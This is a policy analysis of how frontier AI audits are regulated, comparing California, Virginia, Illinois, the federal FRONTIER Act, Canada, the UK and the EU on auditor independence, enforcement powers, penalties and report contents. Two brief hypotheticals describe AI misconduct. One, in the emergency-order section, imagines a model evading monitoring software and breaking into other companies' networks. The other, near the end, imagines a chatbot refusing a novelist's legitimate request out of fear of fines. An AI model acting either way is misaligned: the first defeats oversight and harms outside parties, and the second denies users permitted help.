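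*Disclosure of investments* is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. Staff have to reveal some private finances, and the audit firm has to keep the disclosures current. A reader who learns that the lead auditor owns $200,000 of the developer's shares still can't tell how that affected the report. For an auditor's own staff, a ban on owning shares in the client is better, though it may exclude the client's former employees who can't easily sell theirs.

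*Waiting periods* apply to people moving from an AI company to an auditor and to people moving the other way. Someone who ran a company's safety tests in March should not be auditing them in June, and an auditor who hopes to join the company soon may go easy on it. But developers pay far more than most nonprofits, so a one-year ban on working for developers could put good people off auditing.

Finally, a public body can *inspect the auditors*. This remedy has the best evidence from finance, but it takes skilled staff from an already small pool, and inspectors need their own waiting periods, as the KPMG case shows. The PCAOB's 2025 budget was about $400 million, but an AI equivalent with a dozen audits to inspect would need only a small fraction of that.

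Assigning auditors to companies, paying them centrally and appointing them for fixed terms work best together, because each removes a different way for a company to reward or punish its auditor. Lawmakers have so far preferred milder rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest, which are easier to pass.

### California's two laws and Virginia's study

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and a complementary California bill on September 9, 2026. Under AB 1405, from January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must describe their methods and the standards they apply, keep records for ten years, and report the limits of each audit, including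 any access they lacked. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register after giving them a chance to respond.

Auditors can join the register without passing an exam or proving their competence, so it is not a licence in the usual sense. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills among its members, but the agency would usually learn that a team lacked those skills only after someone complained.

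AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating systems or controls that they designed or ran for the company. It also bars them from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the matter under audit. An earlier draft banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

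The same law lets licensed accountants satisfy its independence rules by following their own profession's standards, so they don't have to obey two sets of rules. The agency passes any violations it finds to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. But the profession's standards come from general accounting practice, and an accountancy licence is no evidence that someone understands dangerous capabilities in AI models.

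California's other new law creates a higher, optional status for auditors, that of independent verification organisation (IVO). According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs by January 1, 2028. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. Each year it must report changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but if someone later sues over harm, a court may consider an audit that met the standards.

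Legislators narrowed this bill considerably. The June version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined, would have set up a commission to write two levels of safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge standards for everything from hospitals to cybersecurity. The final law relies on working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the systems best, but they will also help decide who may check their employers.

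The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) shows that HB 797 only required a state commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organizations was feasible, and to consider licensing if it favoured a framework. The Transparency Coalition overstates this when it writes that the bill directed the commission to recommend licensing legislation. The bill became law on April 8 and took effect on July 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The commission's report was due by November 1, 2026. Legislators budgeted $25,000 for the work, as the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) records.

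### Licences under the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of these measures that would require developers to use a licensed auditor. It is still a bill, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, the firm that performs the annual compliance audit would not need a licence, but it would have to show competence in frontier safety. Neither the firm nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the firm's pay could not depend on the result. The other kind of auditor, an IVO, judges whether safeguards are adequate and would need a licence from the new Under Secretary of Commerce. To get one, it would have to submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and its proposed subcontractors, and show that it was independent of the AI industry.

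That last condition is hard to reconcile with how IVOs would be paid. A very large developer would "retain" its own IVO, which presumably means choosing and paying it. An organisation that does nothing else would get all its income from the industry it must be independent of. The Under Secretary would have to settle in the rules whether fees count against independence. The bill's section on IVOs also sets no minimum term and doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a critical report. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but warns that oversight begins too late without "truly independent verification".

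The bill does give IVOs one strong reason to report weak safeguards. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO that approves a weak safeguard to please a client therefore risks its business. But the threat is credible only if other IVOs can take over the work. If there were just two, a regulator might hesitate to close one, as it might hesitate to close a Big Four accounting firm.

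Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since few organisations would assess a frontier model if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But the bill would also protect careless IVOs, so nearly all their incentive to be careful would have to come from licensing.

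Each year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending and programmes for Congress, would report on how many IVOs exist, how independent they are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps other organisations from becoming IVOs. The GAO could recommend changes but not impose them. Its first report would be due within a year of enactment, possibly before any IVO had finished an assessment.

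### Too few auditors

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a CPA Practice Advisor column published when Illinois passed its audit law, complained that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". Technology trade groups opposing AB 1405 had made much the same point in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said the field lacked standard procedures, rules of conduct for auditors and the resources for complex audits. The criticism is largely fair, but it is a poor argument for waiting, because few people will train as AI auditors if no one is required to hire them.

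The price of an audit should not deter the companies that these laws cover. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an AAL-2 audit starts at $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that just meets the Illinois threshold of $500 million.

Qualified auditors are much scarcer than money. Apollo's review at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years, and covers one subject. If ten developers each needed five reviews of that size a year, the work would take 100 full-time experts. Many people with the right skills already work for the developers. The rest work at a few small organisations, and one of these, METR, is already working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. With so few auditors, random assignment and rotation would mostly move the same people between developers.

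Small organisations also tend to have ties to the industry, even when no developer pays them. Brundage discloses that AVERI's donors include several current and former employees of frontier companies, none of them executives while employed there, and that no single donor provides most of its money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free credits for using their models. AVERI doesn't plan to be a regular auditor, but an organisation that was might need such credits to run thousands of tests, and a developer could withdraw them after a bad report. A common fund should therefore pay for model access as well as salaries.

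Fathom, another of AVERI's donors, promotes the IVO model and sponsored California's SB 813. It also celebrated Virginia's law as the first to advance the idea (Fathom, 2026). The same few groups are designing the market, funding research on it and lobbying for it. This isn't improper, but it means that support from several of them counts for less than it seems to.

### Whom a licence would keep out

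A demanding licence could exclude some of the best auditors. A team of eight biologists may be much better than a large accounting firm at judging whether a model helps with a dangerous virus, but have none of the conflict-of-interest policies, insurance or compliance staff that the firm can easily produce.

Fees could have the same effect. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that running an earlier version of the state's register would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $250,000 a year, nearly the price of the cheapest AAL-1 audit. The state could avoid this by subsidising the register or basing fees on revenue.

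Financial auditing gives some reason to accept losses among small firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These auditors had worse records in earlier reviews than those that stayed, and the auditors that replaced them were more likely to issue warnings about clients at risk of failing. The new rules therefore seem to have driven out mainly the weaker firms. But the large financial firms already knew how to audit, whereas much of the expertise in AI is in small groups. The same rules could easily drive out groups with the needed expertise.

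Unqualified auditors are the opposite danger, and possibly a worse one. If people who didn't know what to look for write a reassuring report, customers and regulators may not ask the questions they should. Brundage worries about auditors producing many poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. A law that requires annual audits but doesn't test auditors' competence, as in Illinois, could encourage this.

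Licensing by subject would reduce both risks. The biologists could qualify to assess biological risks without proving they understand cybersecurity, and a larger firm could take responsibility for the whole audit. The federal bill already allows an IVO to subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who must follow the same rules on conflicts, qualifications and confidentiality. But the larger firm would choose the specialists and might avoid those whose findings upset clients. The regulator could require the firm to publish the specialists' findings in full, or could assign the specialists itself.

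Groups that only test public products should not need a licence. California's definition of a covered audit probably excludes their work, since a university team that tests chatbots from outside isn't assessing a company's internal controls. Their work is also a useful check on the licensed auditors, because a company can't choose the testers, pay them or decline to renew their contract.

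## Powers to compel, correct and punish

A company can ignore even the most independent auditor. FTI Consulting found two years in a row that Pornhub was failing to protect minors, and Pornhub carried on as before. Someone needs the power to make a company open its records, repair a bad safeguard or, in the worst case, switch off a model. An auditor should hold the weaker of these powers, and a public authority should hold the stronger ones.

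| Power, from weak to strong | Who should hold it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents | Auditor | No audit can start without it |
| Compel documents | Public authority, when the auditor asks | A court should be able to review the demand |
| Interview staff | Auditor if the interview is voluntary, authority if it is compulsory | A forced answer could incriminate the employee |
| Enter premises | Auditor by contract, authority by warrant | Offices and computers hold many people's private data |
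| Report to a regulator | Auditor | The regulator may have no other way to learn of the finding |
| Require a correction plan | Authority, on the auditor's advice | An auditor who ordered a repair would later have to judge it |
| Fine | Authority | Private firms should not punish their own clients |
| Halt a model | Authority, for a limited time | Millions of people may depend on the model |

The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that could fine the company would have a financial reason not to. An auditor with several clients might also punish one to please another. Public officials have conflicts of interest too, but courts can overturn their decisions.

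Auditors and authorities need each other most when a company withholds a document. The auditor knows which record is missing and why it matters, but only the authority can force the company to produce it. A good law would let the auditor certify that the company had refused to hand over a necessary record, and then require the authority to demand it within a week or explain why not. Without a deadline, the company could wait for the audit to end.

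Reporting to a regulator is the strongest power an auditor should hold alone. Auditors should be required to report the most serious findings, because a client has less to gain from pressuring an auditor who has no choice.

### From a finding to an order to stop

The FRONTIER Act would create such a duty for IVOs. Suppose an IVO discovers that a model used only by the company's engineers has been evading monitoring software and breaking into other companies' networks. Under the U.S. House text, if the IVO decides that the safeguards are inadequate and that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

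The Secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must first give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to allow it. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a company can't avoid the order by releasing a slightly different model.

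A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order, with written reasons, before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. Without a renewal, the two orders together could stop a model for up to 135 days. The Secretary must lift either order earlier if the danger has passed.

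This timetable is tight for the government too. If the developer waits until the tenth day to ask for a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the developer can start using the model again, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

Until the Secretary issues a final order, a developer can go to court only to argue that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer's only ordinary way to challenge it would seem to be the hearing. There, the Secretary has to disclose the evidence and justify the order, but may also appoint the official in charge.

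A federal court in Washington, D.C., would review final orders. It would have to set a schedule within ten days, and the order would stay in force during the review unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn an order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently. The developer would then have 30 days to appeal.

Two parts of this procedure need work. The bill gives the IVO 72 hours but sets the Secretary no deadline, so a dangerous model could keep running while officials read the referral. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present, which might be true of any model that could plausibly help someone make a biological weapon. A court might instead decide that the catastrophe itself must be close, and the power would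 then rarely apply to dangers that develop slowly. Congress should specify which reading it intends before a Secretary has to interpret the definition.

### Inadequate safeguards without an emergency

The bill is much weaker when safeguards are poor but no harm seems imminent. If the IVO recommends repairs to a model's protections against biological misuse, the developer faces a penalty for failing to answer within 14 days or for giving the government a misleading account. But no section directly requires the developer to make the repairs or to reach the "acceptable" level of risk mitigation. A developer that promised very little might face no consequence worse than having to publish a redacted version of a critical report.

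The Under Secretary's rules on safety frameworks might close this gap. A simpler solution would be to let the Under Secretary order a specific repair by a set date, and let the developer challenge the order in court. Otherwise the government can only wait or shut the model down, and officials will usually wait.

The firm that performs the annual compliance audit would have even less influence. The bill doesn't require it to refer anything to the government, however serious. The developer itself would pass on the report within 30 days of receiving it.

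### What the fines amount to

Under the federal bill, a developer that broke the rules on audits or transparency could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The federal Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that opt in could sue for the money. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

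The smallest company in the "very large" tier has revenue of just over $5 billion in three years, or about $4.6 million a day. An ordinary penalty could take 22% of its daily revenue, and the penalty for defying an order could take more than twice its daily revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same penalties would be 0.7% and 7%. Fixed amounts therefore work worst against the richest developers, which can also afford to train the most powerful models.

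Other laws set fines as a share of revenue. The table gives the maximum for one violation by the company that earns $50 billion a year.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Compared with revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | About 10 minutes, then 32 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | $1 million a day | 0.7% of each day's revenue |
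| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | 7% of each day's revenue |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | 3% of yearly global revenue, or C$10 million if greater | 11 days |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% of yearly global revenue, or £18 million if greater | 37 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of yearly global revenue, or €15 million if greater | 11 days |

Regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty, and a company may fear bad publicity more than a fine. But a penalty equal to half an hour's revenue would deter very little, based on the earlier calculation of when cheating is profitable.

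### Enforcement in Illinois

Illinois would have trouble enforcing its audit law for other reasons. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the final text of SB 315. The amounts match New York's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that legislators added a clause barring lawsuits by private citizens and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

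A company can owe a penalty for making misleading statements or for failing to have an audit, publish a required document, report a critical safety incident or follow its own framework. Refusing to give the auditor a document isn't on this list. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary records isn't the audit the act requires, but the company would surely dispute it. The only daily penalty, of $1,000, is for failing to file an accurate statement of matters such as the company's owners and contact details.

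The auditor also has no clear way to warn the state directly. As in the federal bill, the developer sends the audit report to the state and may redact it first. An auditor could report a critical safety incident, as anyone can, but the developer may impose confidentiality rules that seem to forbid it. A missing safeguard that hasn't led to an incident couldn't be reported this way. The act gives the state no express power to order a repair or halt a model.

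### Canada, Britain and the European Union

Regulators outside the United States have, or may soon have, broader powers, but not all of these powers apply to the systems that chatbot companies use to handle dangerous users.

| | Canada's Digital Safety Commission (proposed) | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Can summon witnesses and demand documents | Can demand documents, interviews and live demonstrations | Can demand documents and test a model |
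| Premises | Can enter with consent or a warrant | Can enter with notice or a warrant | No express power in the rules on models |
| Outside experts | Can make any qualified person an inspector | Can require a report from a "skilled person" | Can appoint independent experts to test a model |
| Corrections | Can order any measure needed for compliance | Can order specific steps | Can request safeguards, restrictions or withdrawal |
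| Chatbots' handling of violent users | Covered directly | Covered in part at most | Mostly outside the rules on models |

The Canadian bill comes closest to addressing the decision that OpenAI faced before the Tumbler Ridge attack. As introduced in June, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The company would also have to give the commission a safety plan that includes its criteria for alerting the police, how often it did so, which forces it alerted and in what circumstances. The public version of the plan would leave out the circumstances.

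The bill does not require a company to alert the police, to have criteria for doing so, or to undergo an annual audit. But the commission's inspectors could demand the files of unreported cases and check them as an auditor would. They could also get a warrant without telling the company in advance, which would make spot checks possible. The commission may appoint anyone it considers qualified as an inspector, so it could give experienced auditors the same legal powers. University researchers would get much less access, because the bill excludes users' conversations from the data they can request.

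How much of this will become law is uncertain. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that a parliamentary committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expected changes. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, notes that which services the bill covers will also depend on regulations the government has not yet drafted. It adds that nothing in the bill would require companies to search proactively for harmful content. A company that looked less hard for violent users could therefore report fewer awkward decisions.

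Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 offers a useful way to keep companies from choosing their own auditors. When Ofcom wants a *skilled person's report*, it can appoint the expert itself or tell the company whom to appoint, and the company pays. Ofcom can also issue an *audit notice*, which requires a company to let officials in, show them how its systems work and help them find what they need. Ofcom uses these powers when it decides it needs to rather than every year, so they work more like an investigation than a routine audit.

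The British act was written mainly for social media and search engines, so it covers a chatbot only if the service has certain features, such as searching the web or letting users share content with each other. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X over sexualised images made with Grok, but said it could not investigate the standalone Grok chatbot for creating them. In February the government promised to extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots. Those rules mainly concern what users might see, so they are poorly suited to cases where a user reveals a planned attack only to the chatbot.

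The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Many large developers have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps them show compliance. Signatories commit to having independent outside evaluators test their most powerful models, but they don't commit to an audit of the company. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed in a similar way, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The shortage of experts could make the second exception common.

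The code concentrates on the same four risks as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*: weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They do not include a user planning a shooting. The Commission has a better chance of addressing that problem through the Digital Services Act, if ChatGPT's audit turns out to cover ordinary conversations.

### Employees and auditors who raise the alarm

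Illinois forbids developers from punishing employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents" for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act. Someone who reviews violent chats would probably not be covered, and neither would an engineer who found a hidden test result by chance. Large developers must also let covered employees report problems anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on the investigation.

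The Illinois protection also applies only when the employee tells state or federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The list omits independent auditors, so an employee who answered an auditor's question truthfully might have less protection than one who called the Attorney General. This is an odd gap in a law that relies on audits, especially after OpenAI dismissed three researchers, at least two of whom had worked with outside organisations. Adding auditors would take one line. The law should also protect the auditor's own staff, since they are not the developer's employees.

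The FRONTIER Act contains no protection for whistleblowers, though employees could use its confidential channel for reporting incidents. The Canadian bill lets employees ask the commission to keep their identity secret, but has no section on retaliation. The EU's general whistleblower law is broader. It has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors' workers as well as direct employees, so it may also protect an auditor's staff.

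### When the auditor is wrong

An auditor who lies deserves a different penalty from one who makes a careless mistake, but the federal bill is lenient with both. Its fines apply only to developers, although it forbids IVOs to knowingly include falsehoods in a report. A dishonest IVO could lose its licence, but victims could sue it only over deaths and serious injuries. Businesses ruined by a $2 billion cyberattack, for example, would get nothing from an IVO that had knowingly approved the model that carried it out. Victims who did sue could not demand internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to get the case dismissed.

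Unlimited liability would be a mistake too. If an auditor earned $1 million for an assessment and had a 0.1% chance of owing $1 billion for a catastrophe, the expected cost would equal the fee. Insurers might refuse to cover such a risk.

Courts have faced this problem with accountants for almost a century. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender sued an audit firm that had approved the accounts of an insolvent rubber importer. New York's highest court refused to make the auditors pay for ordinary carelessness because it feared claims from an unlimited number of strangers. It did allow a claim for fraud, and added that very careless work could be evidence of fraud.

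A similar division would suit AI audits. An IVO that followed its approved methods but made an honest mistake should keep its immunity. One that was grossly careless, for example by approving test results that nobody had read, should pay damages up to a fixed limit, perhaps ten times its fee. One that lied should face a fine and damages without limit. Firms that perform compliance audits get no special immunity under the federal bill or in Illinois, so ordinary law would apply to them.

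### The dispute over stronger powers

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to act before a risk becomes imminent. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. A fixed wait would give assessors time that the FRONTIER Act does not guarantee, but even 90 days is shorter than Apollo's four-month review of a single subject at OpenAI, so assessors would have to start during training.

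David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic already hosts outside evaluators and would find such rules easier to follow than many rivals would. But audits would be a small expense even for the smallest developers required to have them. A compulsory wait might also set back the leading companies most, since they would be the first to have a much stronger model.

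Capture is more likely in details such as who writes the audit standards and who qualifies as an auditor. The Daily Herald reported that concerns from Anthropic and others led Illinois legislators to clarify auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets. Some of those changes may have improved the law. The best safeguard is to keep the rules, publish companies' requests for changes and leave the final decision to people who don't work for a developer.

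Overriding state laws is harder to defend. Supporters can fairly argue that the same model runs in every state, that one strict audit is better than several different ones, and that the federal penalties are larger than those in Illinois. States would also keep a role, because their attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. But the override would take effect on enactment, while the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would begin a year later. Rep. Trahan's office lists existing state laws as targets, although the bill's ban on "new substantive obligations" could be read as sparing them. California could therefore lose a law already in force up to a year before its replacement took effect. Delaying the override until the federal audits had begun would prevent this gap.

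The override might also affect trust and safety by accident. States could probably still require audits of how companies handle violent users, because the ban on state audit rules concerns catastrophic risks. But the ban on state incident reporting is wider and covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A company could argue that the ban blocks a state law requiring it to report dangerous users to the police. Congress should make clear that such laws are still allowed.

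Civil-liberties critics worry more about giving regulators broad powers in advance. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, objects that the Canadian bill leaves roughly 50 key decisions to the cabinet and a commission that does not yet exist. Conservative MP Rachael Thomas sees "big questions" about the scope of the commission's authority (Collins, 2026, *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*). The digital rights group OpenMedia asked MPs to make the commission more independent and to build rights protections into safety plans (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). The government itself lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects (Department of Justice Canada, 2026, *Bill C-34*).

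Supporters can reply that technology changes too fast for Parliament to settle every detail, and that a regulator without powers would have to trust the companies. These points justify flexible technical rules, but not every power in the bill. Inspectors need a warrant or consent to enter an office, but they can demand documents, which could include private conversations, without a judge's approval. Parliament could require that approval before inspectors see chats linked to named users, and let them read copies with codes in place of names without approval.

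The bill also exempts social media companies from taking measures that unreasonably limit users' expression, but the matching section on chatbots has no such exception. A chatbot company worried about a fine of 3% of its revenue might refuse to help a novelist write a murder scene. Copying the exception into the chatbot section would reduce that risk without limiting the commission's investigative powers.

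## What the published report should contain

The Canadian bill would make chatbot companies tell a regulator how often they alert the police. OpenAI has already volunteered such a figure, saying in a post on October 30, 2026 that it had made "over 200" referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. *Trust & transparency*, OpenAI's page of statistics for January to June 2026, gives exact counts of reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (126,597) and emergency requests from governments for users' data (28), but no count of referrals about violence.

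To interpret the figure of 200 referrals, a reader would need to know:

- How many people use the service. With a billion users, 200 referrals is one for every five million. With ten million users, it is one for every 50,000.
- How many chats the software flagged. If flags double and referrals don't, either the software has become less accurate or staff are missing more.
- How many of those flags a person reviewed, and how many were still waiting at the end of the quarter.
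- Which countries the users were in, and who received the reports. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, so the same referral could count as American or Brazilian.
- How long each referral took, starting from the first flag. If 190 took an hour and ten took ten days, the median would be one hour, so the company should also give the number that took more than a day.
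- What the police did. They might arrest the user, find no danger or never reply, and the company should count the cases where it never heard back.
- How many people staff should have referred but didn't, which an auditor can estimate from a sample of unreported cases.

OpenAI's post supplies none of these. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the post also gives no figure for an earlier quarter and no way to check the number independently. The word "referral" also needs a definition, because a company that reports one user to three police forces could count that as one referral or three.

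### The Community Safety Report

In the same post, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. According to Rijo, it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and similar problems, and will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data".

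OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of accounts it bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends, or error rates for the system that guesses whether a user is under 18. It promises "meaningful findings", and Rijo points out that this leaves the company to decide what is meaningful. Neither account of the post mentions a plan for an outsider to check the figures.

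A regular schedule is still useful because readers will notice if a figure from one report is missing from the next. OpenAI could make the promise much stronger by publishing the list of figures now, before it knows what they will be.

The product will also change during the period the first report covers. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is introducing a feature that lets ChatGPT end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that it may pause the account if this happens several times. A user whose chat ends after ten messages may never write the detailed plan that would have led to a referral. Referrals could therefore fall in the last months of 2026 even if just as many people were planning attacks. OpenAI should give separate figures for each quarter and mark the date of every change to its product or its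 referral rule.

Totals also can't show when a safeguard failed to act. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, tested the alerts that OpenAI promises to send parents after dangerous chats. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI could publish the number of alerts it sent without revealing these failures. The sample is small, and OpenAI may treat new accounts differently. If these accounts are typical, though, the result suggests that the system works at most about a fifth of the time.

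### Four documents and their readers

The Community Safety Report will be a company's own transparency report, which needs no auditor. An audit produces up to three more documents, each for different readers.

The *full audit report* is for people who can act on it, mainly the regulator, the company's board and the engineers who have to fix the problems. They need the evidence behind every finding, down to the test log or case number, to check the auditor's reasoning and later see whether a fix worked.

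The *redacted public version* is for researchers, journalists, insurers and other auditors, who need enough detail about the methods to find mistakes in them. An insurer, for example, needs to know whether the auditor planted six test chats or 600, but doesn't need the list of phrases that trigger a flag.

The *short summary* is for users, business customers and legislators, most of whom will read nothing else. It should tell them what the auditor checked, what problems it found and how sure it is of its findings, and two pages should be enough for this.

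The *company's transparency report* gives regular figures between audits. Since the company chooses and calculates these figures, it should mark which ones an auditor has tested. The auditor could give limited assurance on the half-yearly figures and test them thoroughly once a year.

### A model summary

The summary matters most, because it has the most readers. It could have nine parts.

| Part | What it should state | Why readers need it |
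|---|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | The models, products, languages and dates covered, and anything important left out | Many readers will assume that the audit covered the whole company |
| Access granted and refused | What the auditor asked to see, what the company refused and its reasons | A good result means less if the auditor never saw the case files |
| Criteria | The rules the auditor applied, who wrote them and when they last changed | A company can easily pass against a weak rule that it wrote itself |
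| Methods and sample sizes | Files read, tests run and staff interviewed, and who chose them | A clean sample of 300 files proves much less than one of 3,000 |
| Findings by severity | The number at each level, and a plain sentence about each serious one | A single total would count a late training record the same as a skipped weapons test |
| Error rates | Misses and wrongful referrals, each with a range | Without a range, readers will take a rough estimate for an exact figure |
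| Overdue corrections | Repairs the company promised, and how late the unfinished ones are | A company could otherwise promise the same repair every year |
| Auditor's fees and ties | Pay for the audit and for any other work, years with this client, and staff who used to work there | Readers can judge how much the auditor would lose by upsetting the company |
| Company's response | What the company accepts, what it disputes, and what it will do by when | The auditor may be wrong, and the next auditor can check a dated promise |

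Here are two of the parts filled in. All the numbers are invented, and the error rates come from the earlier examples of sampling and planted chats.

| Part | Entry (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| Error rates | Staff reviewed 10,000 cases and referred 200. We estimate that they missed another 98 (range 47 to 179), which is 35% of the people they should have referred (range 21% to 50%). Of the 200 referrals, 20 (10%) were unjustified. We also planted 60 dangerous chats, and the company escalated 45 of them (75%, range 63% to 84%). |
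| Overdue corrections | Last year's audit led to 12 promised repairs. The company finished eight on time and one late. Three are unfinished, and one of these is serious: by March 31 the company was to start repeating its biological weapons tests after any further training. On October 1 it was 184 days late. |

A company could truthfully say that it had completed 75% of its repairs while a serious one remained unfinished, so the report has to identify that one. The auditor should decide how serious each finding is, using a scale set before the audit begins. Otherwise the company could argue afterwards that a missing weapons test was a minor paperwork problem.

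US-listed companies have to disclose what they pay their auditors, split between audit work and other services. Enron's investors could see its consulting payments to Andersen in these disclosures and mostly did nothing, so disclosing fees is no substitute for limiting them. But disclosure costs almost nothing, and neither the Illinois law nor the federal bill requires it for AI audits.

The auditor should write and sign the summary. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both require the developer to publish a "high-level summary" of the findings, but neither requires the auditor to write or approve it, so a developer could soften the findings. In Illinois, this might break the ban on misleading statements. The federal bill has a similar ban, but it covers only the reports that accompany new models, not summaries of compliance audits.

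### Publication rules in three laws

The American and European rules differ most in who gets to read the full text.

| Document | Deadline for publication | What the company may remove | Who receives the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, annual audit | 30 days after the developer receives it | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything the law requires it to remove | No public authority |
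| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | 30 days after the developer receives it | The same, plus details of "risk-prevention mechanisms" | The Under Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | 30 days after the developer receives it | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms and personal information; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The Under Secretary, directly from the IVO; the federal Attorney General on request |
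| Digital Services Act, audit report | Three months after the company receives it | Confidential information; details that could weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users | The European Commission and a national regulator |
| Digital Services Act, standard transparency template | Two months after each reporting period | No separate rule on redaction | Everyone, since there is only one version |

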